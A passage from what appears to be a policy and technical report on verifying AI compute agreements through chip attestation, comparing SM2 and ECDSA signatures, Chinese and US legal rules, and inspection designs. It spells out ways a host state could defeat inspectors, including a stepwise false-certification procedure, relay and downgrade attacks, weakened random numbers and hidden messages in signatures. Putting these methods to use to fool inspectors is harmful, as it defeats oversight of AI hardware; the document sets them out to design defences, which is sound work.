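Another flaw weakened k, the random number used in SM2 encryption. Two pre-release versions of the elliptic-curve code in RustCrypto, a widely used set of Rust libraries, confused units when generating k and requested 32 bits instead of 256. According to Mondoo's *CVE-2026-22698*, this reduced security from the 128-bit level to the 16-bit level, so an attacker could decrypt any message from the ciphertext and the public key. The developers have fixed the flaw.

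The mistake affected encryption, but a similar one in a signing chip would expose the device key. Anyone who checks an SM2 signature computes the point kG. If k had only 32 random bits, a standard search would find it from kG in about 2¹⁶ (65,000) steps, and the formula above would then give the device key. A laptop could do this almost immediately. A manufacturer caught with such a flaw could plausibly call it an accident, and the inspector would have no good way to prove otherwise.

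### Copied keys and relayed challenges

Extracting a key from a finished chip can require acids, microscopes and spare chips to destroy, but the owner can sometimes use an easier attack. Ménétrey and colleagues describe rollback attacks on earlier versions of AMD's technology, in which a cloud provider with physical access could install malicious firmware and read memory the processor was supposed to protect.

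A state that controls the manufacturer can avoid the laboratory by keeping a copy of each key. Whether it can do this depends on where the chip's secret comes from. If the factory generates the secret and fuses it into the silicon, as AMD does, the factory has had it at least once. A physical unclonable function is safer in principle, because the chip derives its secret from tiny random manufacturing differences and the factory never has to choose the secret. The inspector would still need to know that the chip did not reveal the secret during factory testing.

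A relay attack can deceive an inspector without stolen keys. The inspector sends a challenge to the accelerator in rack 12, but a program on the server forwards it to a compliant accelerator in another building. That chip signs a truthful report about itself, which the program returns as though it came from rack 12. All the signatures are valid, the challenge is fresh and the measurement is on the approved list.

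An inventory of chip IDs makes relaying more expensive but does not prevent it. The state needs a real, compliant chip for every ID it claims, but those chips could sit in a warehouse answering challenges while unregistered ones train a model in the racks.

Inspectors could try to detect a relay by timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip 100 kilometres away adds one millisecond to the round trip. If the time a chip takes to prepare and sign a report varies by more than that, inspectors cannot tell from a single measurement whether the chip is in the same room or 100 kilometres away. A more reliable method is to visit, disconnect the server from its network and send the challenge through a cable the inspectors have brought.

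### Who controls the root key

False certification is the easiest method because it requires no accelerator at all. For a state that can direct Hygon, it would go like this:

1. An official generates an SM2 key pair on an ordinary computer.
2. Hygon uses its intermediate key to sign a certificate for the public half and assigns it a plausible chip ID.
3. When the challenge arrives, a program writes a report with that ID, the challenge and an approved measurement.
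4. The program signs the report with the private half.

The inspector's software follows the chain from the root certificate built into Hygon's *csv-rs* to the false key and reports success. Comparing the root certificate with a copy from another source does not help, because the root certificate is genuine.

None of these steps depends on SM2. If Hygon switched to ECDSA, the official would generate an ECDSA key and Hygon would sign it. Huawei's QingTian documents already use ECDSA, and Huawei Cloud still runs the system that certifies them. An inspector who distrusts Hygon because Beijing could direct it has the same reason to distrust QingTian.

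The main argument against making ECDSA a condition of an agreement is that it would take effort to negotiate and might conflict with Chinese law, but would not stop the host's easiest method of cheating.

A good reply is that an inspectorate can limit false certification with other measures, such as recording the keys of real chips in person and refusing all others, but a secret weakness in the SM2 curve would defeat them. The state could compute the private key of a chip that the inspector had personally registered. It wouldn't need the manufacturer's help, so no whistleblowing engineer or suspicious certificate would expose it. On this view, the algorithm could be the weakest point in a well-designed inspection system, even though it matters little in a badly designed one.

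The reply is right about the consequences, but it depends on a weakness for which there is no evidence. It also does not justify choosing ECDSA on a NIST curve, since Beijing could raise the same objection to that. A negotiator who took the risk seriously would ask for a curve that neither government chose. Even then, the manufacturer could make k predictable, which has nearly the same effect as a weak curve and works with every algorithm discussed here. It therefore makes sense for negotiators to focus first on the root key, then on how chips generate keys and random numbers, and only then on the curve.

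#### China's view of American chips

Chinese officials can make all these arguments in reverse. The NSA designed the NIST curves, and Sedlacek and colleagues list several cases that make people suspicious of the agency. One is Dual EC DRBG, a random-number generator that became an American standard and that cryptographers widely believe the NSA backdoored. Anyone who knows the secret behind such a back door could use it to predict k.

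In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls in Washington for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors.

Under a reciprocal agreement, Chinese inspectors would check American data centres, and Washington would have influence over the root key. American companies might resist an order to certify false devices, and some could challenge it in court, but a Chinese inspector could hardly base a verdict on that possibility. Both sides therefore have an interest in a system that works even if the other side's manufacturer lies.

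### Remedies

#### Recording keys in front of inspectors

The most direct remedy is to stop relying on the root key. Inspectors visit the data centre, connect directly to each accelerator, send it a challenge and record the public key that verifies its response. They then seal the server and afterwards accept only reports that verify against a recorded key. If the manufacturer later signs a certificate for a chip that does not exist, inspectors will reject that chip's reports because its key was never recorded.

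The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, uses a similar method with its metal seals. Each seal has unique marks on the inside, which the agency photographs before use. After an inspector removes the seal and brings it back, the agency compares the marks with the photographs. The host can break a seal but would struggle to replace it with a copy.

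Even after inspectors record a chip's key, the key may already have been copied at the factory, the chip may generate predictable values of k, and the box that responds may not contain the accelerator it is supposed to. Recorded keys also give inspectors no information about accelerators in a building they have never visited. At five minutes per chip, recording 10,000 keys would take more than 800 hours, so inspectors at a large data centre would want to record whole servers at once.

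#### Public logs of certificates

The manufacturer could instead publish every device certificate in a log that anyone can add to but nobody can delete from. Inspectors would reject any chip whose certificate was missing from the log. Web browsers already use such logs to catch certificates that an authority should not have issued.

A website's owner can spot a certificate in the log that they never requested, but an imaginary accelerator has no owner to notice its entry, which looks like any other. The log is more useful for comparing the number of certificates with the number of chips made. If Hygon had certified 120,000 DCUs but its factory had made only 100,000, the excess would suggest false certificates. This comparison requires independent production figures, perhaps from the foundry, and the state could still hide some false certificates by matching them to real chips that it had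 scrapped.

A log also records when each certificate was added, so a state could not respond to a surprise inspection by inventing certificates and claiming that they were two years old. However, rivals would see how many accelerators a company makes, which Chinese chipmakers under American export controls may be very reluctant to reveal. The log could publish hashes of the certificates instead, which would let inspectors check a particular chip without reading the other certificates, but rivals could still count the entries.

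#### Sampling and opening chips

Only a physical examination can show whether a device key is inside an accelerator. After the data centre has declared its inventory, inspectors could choose chips at random and take them apart.

The number of chips inspectors need to examine depends on how much cheating they want to detect. If a fraction f of the declared chips is false and the inspectors examine m of the declared chips, the chance of finding at least one false chip is 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ. To have a 95% chance, they would need to examine 59 chips if 5% were false, and 299 if 1% were false. These numbers hardly depend on the size of the data centre, so sampling is most attractive for large ones.

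The formula assumes that an examiner always recognises a false chip. An empty package or a disguised computer would be obvious, but a weak random-number generator might not be. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues showed in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013) how to weaken a generator of the kind Intel used by changing only the doping of some transistors, meaning the traces of other elements that determine how the silicon conducts. The wiring stayed the same, so an ordinary image of the chip would look right, and the output still passed standard tests of randomness. Other researchers later found ways to see such changes with electron microscopes, but checking every relevant transistor in hundreds of accelerators this way would be slow and expensive.

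Opening a chip also exposes the manufacturer's design, so the two sides might agree to examine only the security block that contains the key and the random-number generator. Even a host that isn't cheating could object to this limited examination.

#### Modules supplied by inspectors

The inspectors could also bring their own signing device and attach it to the server. They would make the device, generate its key and hold the root key, so the host's manufacturer could not certify a false device. The host's law might not permit the device, however.

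The CTBTO, the organisation preparing to enforce the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, has a similar arrangement. Its seismic and other monitoring stations are in many countries, and local institutions often operate them. The stations sign their data at the source, inside equipment that detects tampering. The CTBTO runs the certificate system, so a host can operate a station but cannot certify a false one. IAEA cameras in nuclear plants similarly use signed images and sealed housings.

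In one respect, the comparison makes AI verification look more reliable than it is. Many seismometers, including some in other countries, detect the same earthquake or explosion, so false data from one station would conflict with the rest. An accelerator measures its own firmware, and no second instrument checks the result.

A module beside the accelerator also receives only what the server sends it. It can prove that certain data passed through a cable at a certain time, but if the accelerator's firmware sends a false report, the module will sign it. Its records are more reliable when they cover something the host cannot easily fake, such as network traffic between accelerators or the power they draw. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes such devices among six largely independent ways of checking compliance. One relies on security features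 built into the chips, two on separate monitoring devices and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The paper warns that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not faced serious testing. Its approach suits the problem here because a state that can direct its chipmaker can defeat evidence from the chip's own security features, but would have to defeat the other kinds separately.

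The host will fear that the module is spying. American cryptographers faced this problem in the 1970s and 1980s while working on seismic stations to monitor a test ban with the Soviet Union. The host wanted to read everything that left the station, and the other side wanted proof that the host had not changed it. Signing the data without encrypting it seemed to satisfy both, until Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories realised that the signature itself could carry a hidden message.

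SM2 signatures have this property too. A module can set k to a message instead of drawing it at random. An inspector who knows the module's key d can then recover the message with k = s + (r + s)d, which in the toy example gives 16 + 17 × 5 = 101, or 6 modulo 19. A real signature could carry up to about 32 bytes. At that rate, smuggling out a large AI model would take billions of reports, but one report could carry an encryption key.

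The host can close this channel by contributing to k:

1. The module draws a number k₀ and gives the host the point k₀G, which does not reveal k₀.
2. The host replies with a random number c.
3. The module signs with k = k₀ + c.
4. The host checks that the x-coordinate of k₀G + cG equals r − e before it lets the report out.

The module had to commit to k₀ before it received c, so it could not choose k. The same procedure does not protect an inspector from a Chinese chip with a predictable random number generator, because a state that can predict k₀ will also see the inspector's c and can compute k from the two.

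Each side will suspect a module that the other has built. Researchers on warhead verification, including a joint British and Norwegian project, have worked on the same problem with radiation detectors. One answer is for the two sides to design the instrument together and build several identical copies. They pick one at random for use, and each side takes others home to dismantle. A saboteur would have to tamper with a large share of the copies to have a good chance of affecting the one in use, and would then run a high risk that the other side finds a tampered copy. This should be easier for a small module than for an accelerator, because the designers can use an old, simple manufacturing process and include only the sensor, the clock and the signing circuit.

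## Getting permission to verify under Chinese and foreign rules

The permissions an inspector needs depend on what crosses the Chinese border. A signed report can usually leave China without involving the cryptography regulators. Licensing rules may apply to inspection equipment and chips because they are physical goods, and the inspector's own government may add restrictions.

| What crosses the border | Permission | Who decides |
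|---|---|---|
| A signed report | Release of the data, if it counts as "important data" | Cyberspace Administration of China |
| | Use of SM2 by a foreign government agency | The agency's security officials, under national rules |
| Inspection equipment | Export licence from the inspector's own country, for some equipment | In the United States, usually the Commerce Department |
| | Chinese import licence, for a few kinds of device | Ministry of Commerce, with the State Cryptography Administration |
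| | Chinese export licence to take specialised test equipment home | The same two bodies |
| A Chinese chip | Chinese export licence, if the chip or its documents are on the control list | The same two bodies |
| | Acceptance of the laboratory's results | National certification bodies, or the parties to an agreement |

### Checking a report abroad

China's 2023 Regulations cover commercial cryptography activities inside China, so an inspector who runs gmsm or OpenSSL in Geneva needs no Chinese licence to check an SM2 signature. But the data centre is in China, and Chinese law governs what it sends.

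#### Limits on sending chip data out of China

A company that wants to send "important data" abroad must first pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration. Under rules from March 2024, it has to apply only if the authorities have told it, or announced publicly, that its data are important. According to CISTEC, a Japanese organisation that studies trade controls, a recommended national standard from the same year counts data on export-controlled technology as important. CISTEC concluded that the data rules and the export rules could now both apply to the same material.

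A single attestation probably falls outside both, because it contains only a hash of the firmware. A full set of reports is more sensitive because it reveals how many accelerators a data centre has, and officials could classify that inventory as important even if each report is harmless on its own.

Firmware and design documents are harder cases. According to CISTEC's translation, the State Council's regulations on dual-use items, in force since December 2024, cover technical data and treat gifts and cooperation, as well as sales, as exports. They also apply when a Chinese company provides a controlled item to a foreign organisation or individual. The law firm Morrison Foerster thinks this could include transfers within China if ownership passes to a foreign party. An inspector who reads documents in a secure room in Beijing does not come to own them, but a manufacturer would still be wise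 to ask the Ministry of Commerce first.

Which rules apply also depends on whom the inspector works for. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body without official approval. This arguably doesn't cover an international inspectorate, but it would cover an American export-control investigator. The same article requires the authorities to handle such requests under the treaties China has joined, so an agreement could set out how they give approval.

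#### US rules on validated cryptography

An American agency may be unable to rely on SM2 even though its engineers can perform the computations. FIPS 140-3 is the US federal standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that carries out cryptographic operations. An agency that uses cryptography to protect sensitive unclassified information must use a module validated by a joint American and Canadian programme, and the module must use algorithms that NIST has approved. NIST treats data protected only by unvalidated cryptography as unprotected. It has approved ECDSA, but not SM2 or SM3.

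These rules cover verifying signatures as well as making them. FIPS 186-5, the federal signature standard, specifies both operations. NIST has separate transition rules for the two, which let agencies keep verifying old signatures from some algorithms they may no longer sign with. This exception doesn't cover SM2, because NIST never approved it.

However, the rules apply to cryptography that protects federal information. A mistake in checking a signature before installing a software update could expose an agency's own systems, while a mistake in checking a report from a Chinese accelerator would mislead the agency about a foreign data centre without leaving federal data unprotected. The agency could reasonably treat the SM2 calculation as analysis of evidence and then protect its own copy of the report with approved algorithms.

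Neither standard mentions treaty verification, so a cautious security official could reject this reading. The official would have a stronger case if a federal system acted on the result automatically, for example by admitting a machine to a network.

If FIPS 140-3 applies, the agency head cannot waive it, because the statute that makes these standards compulsory gives agencies no power to waive them. The President can modify the standards, and the Commerce Department could approve SM2 through the usual process. Military and intelligence systems generally follow separate rules set by the NSA.

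Buying a validated product that includes SM2 would not solve the problem either, because its certificate would give no assurance about SM2. A module can pass validation with unapproved algorithms inside it, as long as its maker doesn't count them as part of the module's approved security.

### Bringing verification equipment into China

China requires import licences for only a few cryptographic products. The 2025 licence catalogue lists four:

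- encrypted telephones
- encrypted fax machines
- cipher machines and cards, whose main function is cryptography, if they encrypt at 10 gigabits per second or more
- VPN devices, which create encrypted connections between networks, if they run at that speed or more

All four entries also set minimum key lengths, but almost any modern algorithm exceeds them. The minimum for elliptic curves is 128 bits, while SM2 and the usual ECDSA curves use 256 or more.

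An ordinary laptop with verification software is not on the list, because cryptography is not its main function. The signing module that inspectors might attach to a server should also be off the list, because the speed threshold for cipher machines applies to encryption and the module only signs. A device that recorded and encrypted traffic between accelerators could exceed 10 gigabits per second, and its owner would then have to argue that its main function was recording.

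The inspectors' telephones could cause more trouble than their test equipment, because the entry for encrypted telephones has no speed threshold. It could cover a secure handset that inspectors use to call headquarters.

#### The exemption for consumer products

Ordinary smartphones are exempt because neither import licensing nor export control applies to cryptography in mass consumer products. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the State Cryptography Administration has explained that the public must be able to buy such products without restriction through normal retail channels for personal use, and that users must not be able to change the cryptographic function easily.

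An inspectorate could therefore do much of its work with equipment bought at retail. Custom-built modules and data-centre accelerators would not qualify.

#### Applying for a licence

The importer applies through the Ministry of Commerce's provincial office, according to Inside Privacy, a law-firm blog. The 2023 Regulations require a copy of the contract or agreement, a technical description of the cryptography, and proof of who will use it and for what. The ministry, together with the State Cryptography Administration, then has 45 working days (nine weeks) to decide. That much notice would defeat the purpose of a surprise inspection, so inspectors would need licences in advance.

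Customs officers can also question an item that arrives without a licence, and they hold it until the ministry decides whether it needs one. Sending the equipment to a bonded warehouse does not avoid this, because the licensing rules apply there too.

Software is easier to bring in. Fu, Zhou and Tan found that commerce officials disagreed about whether downloading foreign cryptographic software counts as importing it. China's customs authority says that online downloads are outside its remit, so the three lawyers think enforcement is unlikely. In 2017, China also abolished the permit that foreigners needed to use cryptographic products there.

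#### Taking the equipment home

An inspector may need a Chinese export licence for equipment that needed no import licence. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) export control list includes devices specially designed to test, evaluate or verify controlled cryptographic products, as well as software and technology specially designed for using them. A custom tester for a controlled security chip would meet this description, but a general-purpose laptop would not.

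The inspector could leave the tester in China, but could not then check at home whether anyone had tampered with it. Any measurements stored in its memory would raise the data-transfer questions again.

The equipment's country of origin may also restrict its export. The US Commerce Department controls exports of many cryptographic and electronic products to China, so American inspectors might need US permission before applying for China's.

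#### Who may test and certify in China

Organisations that test commercial cryptography and issue results to the public as proof need approval from the State Cryptography Administration. Under its 2023 measures, an applicant must be a legal entity that is at least two years old and has at least one year's experience in cybersecurity testing. Foreign-invested companies can apply if they also comply with the rules on foreign investment. Certification bodies need separate approval from the market regulator, which consults the Administration.

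It is uncertain whether an arms inspector would need this approval. The inspector's findings are meant to serve as proof, but they would go to the parties to an agreement rather than to the public. Anyone who tests for the public without approval can have the proceeds confiscated and be fined 100,000 to 300,000 yuan, or up to three times the proceeds if these are at least 300,000 yuan. An agreement should therefore state that inspection is not commercial testing.

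If the equipment stays in a data centre that is critical information infrastructure, the duty to use certified products and reviewed algorithms could also apply to it. The 2023 Regulations also require a national security review when an operator buys network products containing cryptography that may affect national security. Inspectors might avoid that review by lending a module to the operator, since the operator would not be buying anything, but a loan would not remove the duty to use certified products.

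### The bar on officials demanding source code

Article 31 of the Cryptography Law bars cryptography regulators and other relevant departments from requiring companies or testing bodies to disclose source code or other proprietary information about cryptography. This does not bind a foreign inspector, who does not work for a Chinese department. The inspector may ask Hygon for its firmware source code, and Hygon may agree if export controls allow it.

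The bar could still obstruct an inspection. If Hygon refused, the inspector could not rely on the regulators to compel it, because the bar applies to them. A promise by the Chinese government to hand over a company's source code would conflict with its own law unless the company consented or the legislature created an exception.

The bar on demanding source code might give the inspectors' equipment some protection. The 2023 Regulations extend it to organisations that import and export commercial cryptography, which could include a company that brings a module into China for an inspectorate. If it does, regulators could not demand the module's source code as a condition of entry. They could still require the technical description, visit the site and copy relevant documents, and the bar would not stop Chinese engineers from taking the module apart. If the inspectorate brought in the module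 without such a company, the bar might not apply.

### Testing a Chinese chip in a foreign laboratory

A foreign laboratory can look for weak random numbers or hidden copies of the device key with instruments that inspectors could not easily take to a data centre, but the chip must first leave China. MOFCOM's export control list covers two kinds of security chip. The first contains algorithms made specially for sectors such as electricity, tax, policing or finance, and is controlled at any speed. The second contains algorithms of any kind with keys above the minimum lengths, and either encrypts at least 10 gigabits or makes at least 50,000 signatures per second.

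The list defines a security chip as any integrated circuit that performs at least some cryptographic operations, key management or random-number generation. An accelerator could fit this definition. If it only signed the reports that interest the inspector, at a few per second, it would be well below the speed thresholds for a licence. But a modern accelerator exchanges data with its host at hundreds of gigabits per second, and if it encrypts that traffic, it is probably fast enough to need one.

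A whole server might instead need a licence for its computing power. The list controls computers above 8 "weighted teraflops", a measure that counts only 64-bit arithmetic. Speed is multiplied by 0.9 for vector processors, which work on long rows of numbers at once, and by 0.3 for other processors. The limit is therefore about 8.9 trillion 64-bit operations per second for vector processors and 26.7 trillion for others. Chips that cannot do 64-bit arithmetic count as zero, which could exempt some AI accelerators.

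The laboratory would also want the design documents. China controls exports of technology specially designed for developing or producing a listed chip, and in 2020 it added the design of cryptographic chips to a separate catalogue of restricted technologies. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2021), lawyers at Han Kun, think export control takes precedence when both regimes cover the same technology. If a technology is only in the catalogue, the company must get a letter of intent from the ministry before starting substantive negotiations with the laboratory.

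The authorities cut that catalogue from 164 entries to 134 in December 2023, according to another Han Kun analysis, so a manufacturer would have to check whether the cryptography entries are still in it.

If a licence could have a major effect on national security or foreign policy, the ministry must refer the application to the State Council, and the limit of 45 working days no longer applies. Sending an AI chip to a foreign government's inspectors could easily qualify. An exporter that ships a controlled item without a licence can be fined five to ten times the value of the illegal trade, or 500,000 to 5 million yuan if that value is below 500,000 yuan. A manufacturer would therefore have good reason to refuse to ship the chip until it had the licence.

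American rules would also affect the laboratory. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using certain advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend, could violate US export controls. It said it did not intend to penalise anyone who obtained such a chip only for technical analysis, but it can change this enforcement policy without new legislation.

#### What a European certificate covers

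Some Chinese chips have received European certification. sec-certs, a database of security certificates, lists two Dutch certificates for security chips from CEC Huada Electronic Design, issued in May 2024 and May 2025. Both are Common Criteria certificates, which confirm that a laboratory has tested a product against its developer's security claims. The laboratory, SGS Brightsight, evaluated both chips at level 6 of 7, with one extra requirement. At that level, a developer has to let the evaluators examine its full implementation, so a Chinese company that is reluctant to show its designs to foreigners may still do so for commercial certification.

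The certificates would help an inspector because the security claims include random-number generation and resistance to physical attack. But the reports on both chips put SM1, SM2, SM3 and SM4 "out of scope as there are no security claims" for them. The laboratory might therefore have found the random-number generator sound without checking whether the SM2 code used it correctly or leaked the secret number k.

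This exclusion is not a finding that the Chinese algorithms are weak. The report on the 2024 chip also excludes Ed25519, a NIST-approved signature algorithm. The claims for that chip cover elliptic-curve cryptography in general, but an inspector cannot assume that they cover SM2, which the report excludes by name.

A rule restricts which algorithms an American agency may use. One of these certificates gives a European agency no test result for SM2, but it does not forbid the agency to use the algorithm. The agency could pay for another evaluation that included SM2, if the developer agreed to make a claim about SM2 and the certification body accepted it. Acceptance would not be automatic, because European certifiers work from a list of agreed cryptographic mechanisms.

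### What an agreement would have to say

Negotiators need to know which obstacles come from legislation and which come from agency policy, because officials can often change agency policy without a new law.

| Obstacle | Where it comes from | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese licences for equipment and chips | Law, with lists that agencies maintain | The ministry, by granting licences or changing the lists with the other agencies |
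| Assessment before important data leave China | Law | The Cyberspace Administration, by approving the transfer |
| Approval of testing bodies in China | State Council regulation | The State Council, or the cryptography regulator for one laboratory |
| Validated modules for protecting US federal data | Law and a federal standard | Congress, or the President by modifying the standard |
| SM2's absence from the US approved list | Federal standards | The Commerce Department |
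| Treating a treaty check as protection of federal data | Agency policy | The agency's security officials |
| No SM2 claims in the Dutch certificates | The scope of each evaluation | The developer, with the certification body's consent |

Much of this would not require new legislation. Chinese law already lets the ministry license what it controls, and an American agency could adopt the narrower reading of FIPS 140-3 on its own. A political statement by the two presidents could prompt the ministry and the agency to act, but it could not suspend a statute.

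The clause on algorithms should name SM2 and SM3 by their ISO/IEC standards and specify the curve, the user IDs and the report format. It should also say that each side accepts a valid signature as evidence of which key signed the report, without approving the algorithm for its own systems. That would support the American agency's argument that it is examining evidence rather than protecting data. The parties would also need a procedure for adding algorithms, since the threat from quantum computers has led NIST to propose withdrawing ECDSA by 2035.

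The agreement should list the laboratories whose results both sides accept and require them to test SM2 signing, key generation and random numbers. A high Common Criteria level is not enough if the evaluation did not cover SM2. China is also not a member of the Common Criteria recognition arrangement, and the United States generally recognises foreign certificates only up to level 2 unless they follow an internationally agreed profile. China should issue standing export licences for the sample chips and documents the laboratories need.

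The Chemical Weapons Convention, which both China and the United States have joined, provides a precedent for a waiver covering inspection equipment. It forbids the inspected state to restrict equipment on an approved list. The state may examine the equipment when it arrives, and inspectors may communicate with their headquarters in code. A similar clause for AI inspections should cover taking equipment out of the country as well as bringing it in, and should specify who may open a device and read its memory.

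The agreement also needs to list the data that inspectors may take out of China, with advance approval from the Cyberspace Administration. Chip IDs, challenges, measurements, signatures and certificates would be enough to check a report. Firmware and source code need separate terms, including the manufacturer's consent and where inspectors may read them.

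## Designing a chip that signs for both sides

If an agreement obliged both sides to treat a valid SM2 signature as evidence, the inspector would need no other signature from the chip. Officials whose approved software cannot check SM2, or inspectors who distrust the SM2 curve, might still want an ECDSA signature. Engineers could provide it in several ways, which differ in who could forge a report and who could prevent the other side from accepting one.

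### Five designs and whom they require each side to trust

| Design | What the inspector has to trust | What the host has to accept |
|---|---|---|
| SM2 only, with foreign verification software | The manufacturer and SM2 | Nothing new |
| One chip with two device keys and two certificate chains | The manufacturer and whichever algorithm the inspector checks | ECDSA code and a second key in the chip |
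| One report with two signatures | The manufacturer and at least one of the two algorithms | The same, plus a new report format |
| A gateway that checks SM2 and re-signs with ECDSA | The manufacturer, SM2 and whoever runs the gateway | A gateway, probably under foreign control |
| A separate security module beside the accelerator | The module's maker, and the accelerator's firmware for anything the module cannot observe | Equipment that it may suspect of spying |

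Adding ECDSA does not stop a dishonest manufacturer from certifying false keys. The SM2-only design requires no change to the chip, and the verification software already exists. The other designs are worth their extra complexity only if they offer something the SM2-only design lacks.

#### Two device keys

A chip with two device keys signs with whichever algorithm the inspector requests. Recent versions of SPDM make this easier. Under version 1.3 of DMTF's *SPDM Specification*, a device can have several key pairs for the algorithm the two ends negotiate. Version 1.4, which DMTF published in May 2025, adds "banks" of certificates. Each bank has up to eight slots for certificates with the same signing algorithm (Hilland and Henning, 2025, *Updates On SPDM Specifications*). A chip could keep its SM2 certificates in one bank and its ECDSA certificates in another.

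The ISO/IEC edition of SPDM contains version 1.3.1, which lacks certificate banks, so negotiators who wanted them would have to cite DMTF's own document. They should also check the software, because DMTF lists version 1.4 among the versions libspdm follows but has not yet implemented the messages that version 1.4 added.

This design is more useful if the two chains lead to different root keys. SPDM places few restrictions on the contents of certificates in slots other than slot 0, and some devices let an outside party install them. During a visit, the inspectorate could sign the chip's ECDSA public key with its own root key and install the resulting certificate. The manufacturer could then no longer pass the ECDSA check with a made-up accelerator, although it could still cheat if it had kept a copy of the chip's private key.

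Two valid chains do not prove that both keys are in the same chip, so the inspector should record the two public keys on the same visit, over the same direct cable.

#### Two signatures on one report

In this design, the chip writes one report and signs it with both keys. SPDM does not support this because the two ends cannot negotiate two algorithms of the same kind, such as two signature algorithms, for one exchange (DMTF, *SPDM 1.4 Features Overview*, 2025). A manufacturer would need its own format, or the inspector would have to run the exchange twice.

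An inspector who requests two reports from the chip can link them by mixing a hash of the first signed report into the second challenge. The second signature then shows that the chip answered after the first report existed, but not that the same firmware was running both times.

#### A gateway

A gateway is a computer that receives the SM2 report, checks it and signs a statement of the result with ECDSA. Officials whose tools accept only ECDSA can then read the result without new software.

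The gateway can also sign a false statement, so it adds a party to trust without removing any. If the host runs it, the ECDSA signature gives no more assurance than the host's own claim. The inspectorate should run the gateway and make it forward the inspector's challenge to the chip, because otherwise the gateway could answer with old reports. The gateway should also attach the original SM2 report to each statement, so that anyone with SM2 software can repeat the check.

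#### A separate module

Only a module that the inspectorate supplies, or that the two sides build together, puts a signing key outside the host manufacturer's control from the start. Its weakness is the connection to the accelerator, because the module signs whatever it receives. The accelerator can keep its SM2 signature, and the module then adds an ECDSA signature over the whole SM2 report, so the inspector gets two signatures from devices with different makers.

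### Rules for accepting two signatures

An inspector who receives two signatures must decide whether to accept either one or require both. If either one suffices, a forger needs to break only the weaker algorithm, so adding ECDSA to an SM2 chip can only make forgery easier. If the inspector requires both, the forger has to break both algorithms.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a state can secretly forge SM2 signatures, a 2% chance that it can forge ECDSA signatures, and no connection between the two. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the rule matters:

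| Rule | Chance that the state can forge an acceptable report |
|---|---|
| SM2 only | 1% |
| Either signature suffices | 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 = 2.98% |
| Both signatures required | 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.02% |

The last figure is correct only if the two failures are independent. That is plausible for secret weaknesses in the curves, because different governments chose them. Even if Beijing knew a weakness in the SM2 curve and Washington knew one in the NIST curve, each would still have to break the other's curve to forge both signatures. Requiring both signatures is therefore an alternative to finding a curve that neither government chose.

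If one chip holds both keys and its manufacturer is dishonest, the two signatures do not fail independently. A factory that copies one device key can copy the other, and a predictable random-number generator can expose the secret number k in both algorithms. Two signatures from one chip protect the inspector mainly against someone breaking one of the algorithms, which is one of the less likely ways for a state to cheat.

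Hygon's certificate code already follows the weaker rule, accepting a certificate if at least one signature slot is valid. If Hygon added ECDSA to the slots without changing the rule, its certificates would be only as secure as the weaker algorithm.

#### Who can block acceptance

Requiring both signatures gives each side a veto. The host could switch off the ECDSA key in a firmware update, or a Chinese regulator could order an operator to stop using it. The inspectorate could withdraw the certificate it issued for that key. In each case, an honest accelerator would start failing inspections.

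Innocent faults would have the same effect. If they caused each signature to fail once in 1,000 reports, a data centre with 10,000 accelerators would produce about 20 reports with only one valid signature in every round of checks. An inspectorate could not treat each one as a violation.

A more workable rule would accept reports with two valid signatures, reject those with none, and investigate those with only one. The investigation could start with a new challenge on the same day, followed by a visit if the fault persisted. The agreement should set a time limit for investigations, because a host that could keep reports "under investigation" indefinitely would in effect have the weaker rule.

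#### Signatures from devices with different makers

Sandia National Laboratories spent nearly two decades on a similar problem for treaty monitoring. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* describes its solution, which chains two or more authentication channels so that each party has to trust only the part it contributed. A forgery goes undetected only if all the parties collude. None of the data has to be kept secret from any party.

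An accelerator and a separate module could work this way if the inspector required both signatures. However, the Sandia paper assumes that the equipment collecting the data works properly and that a cheat can manipulate the data only after it is collected. An accelerator that measures its own firmware falsely breaks that assumption, and any number of signatures would then protect a false measurement.

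### Downgrade attacks

A chip that supports two algorithms usually has to agree with the inspector on one of them. The data centre carries the messages between them, so it can interfere with the negotiation:

1. The inspector offers ECDSA and SM2.
2. A program on the data centre's server deletes ECDSA from the offer and passes the rest to the chip.
3. The chip sees only SM2 and chooses it.
4. The inspector receives an SM2 report and concludes that the chip does not support ECDSA.

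This is a downgrade attack, and it works equally well for a state that can exploit only SM2 or only ECDSA.

To prevent this attack, the data that the chip signs should include the inspector's original list. SPDM does this by signing the transcript, which includes the negotiation messages. In the attack above, the chip signs a transcript containing the shortened offer, while the inspector computes the hash from the original offer, which lists both algorithms. The hashes differ, so signature verification fails. Hygon's DCU report lacks this protection because it has no field for the inspector's list, but SM2 is its only signature algorithm, so an attacker can't make the chip switch to another.

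SPDM 1.3 also lets a device send a list of every algorithm it supports, if both ends can handle large messages. An inspector could record this list on the first visit and ask for an explanation if an algorithm later disappeared from it.

Signing the list of offered algorithms protects the negotiation only while every algorithm on it is secure. Someone who can forge SM2 signatures can sign a false transcript that contains the inspector's full offer. Even a slow attack on SM2 may be enough, because the forger needs to recover the device key only once and can do so before the next challenge arrives. An inspector who no longer trusts an algorithm therefore has to remove it from the offer.

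The chip may also cause the downgrade. According to a patch on LKML, the Linux kernel's mailing list, the responding device selects the signature algorithm, the hash for signatures and the hash for measurements. A dishonest chip could follow the protocol exactly and always choose the algorithm its government prefers.

An inspector can avoid this by offering the chip only one signature algorithm and one hash at a time. Signature algorithms and hashes are listed separately, so a chip offered several of each might mix them. For example, a test in SANBlaze's *SPDM V1 4* offers both ECDSA on the P-384 curve and SM2, along with both SHA-384 and SM3, and a chip might combine SM2 with SHA-384. It is safer to offer only SM2 and SM3, then only ECDSA and SHA-384, and to require an answer to both offers from every chip that the inventory lists as supporting them.

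### Why both signatures must cover the same measurement

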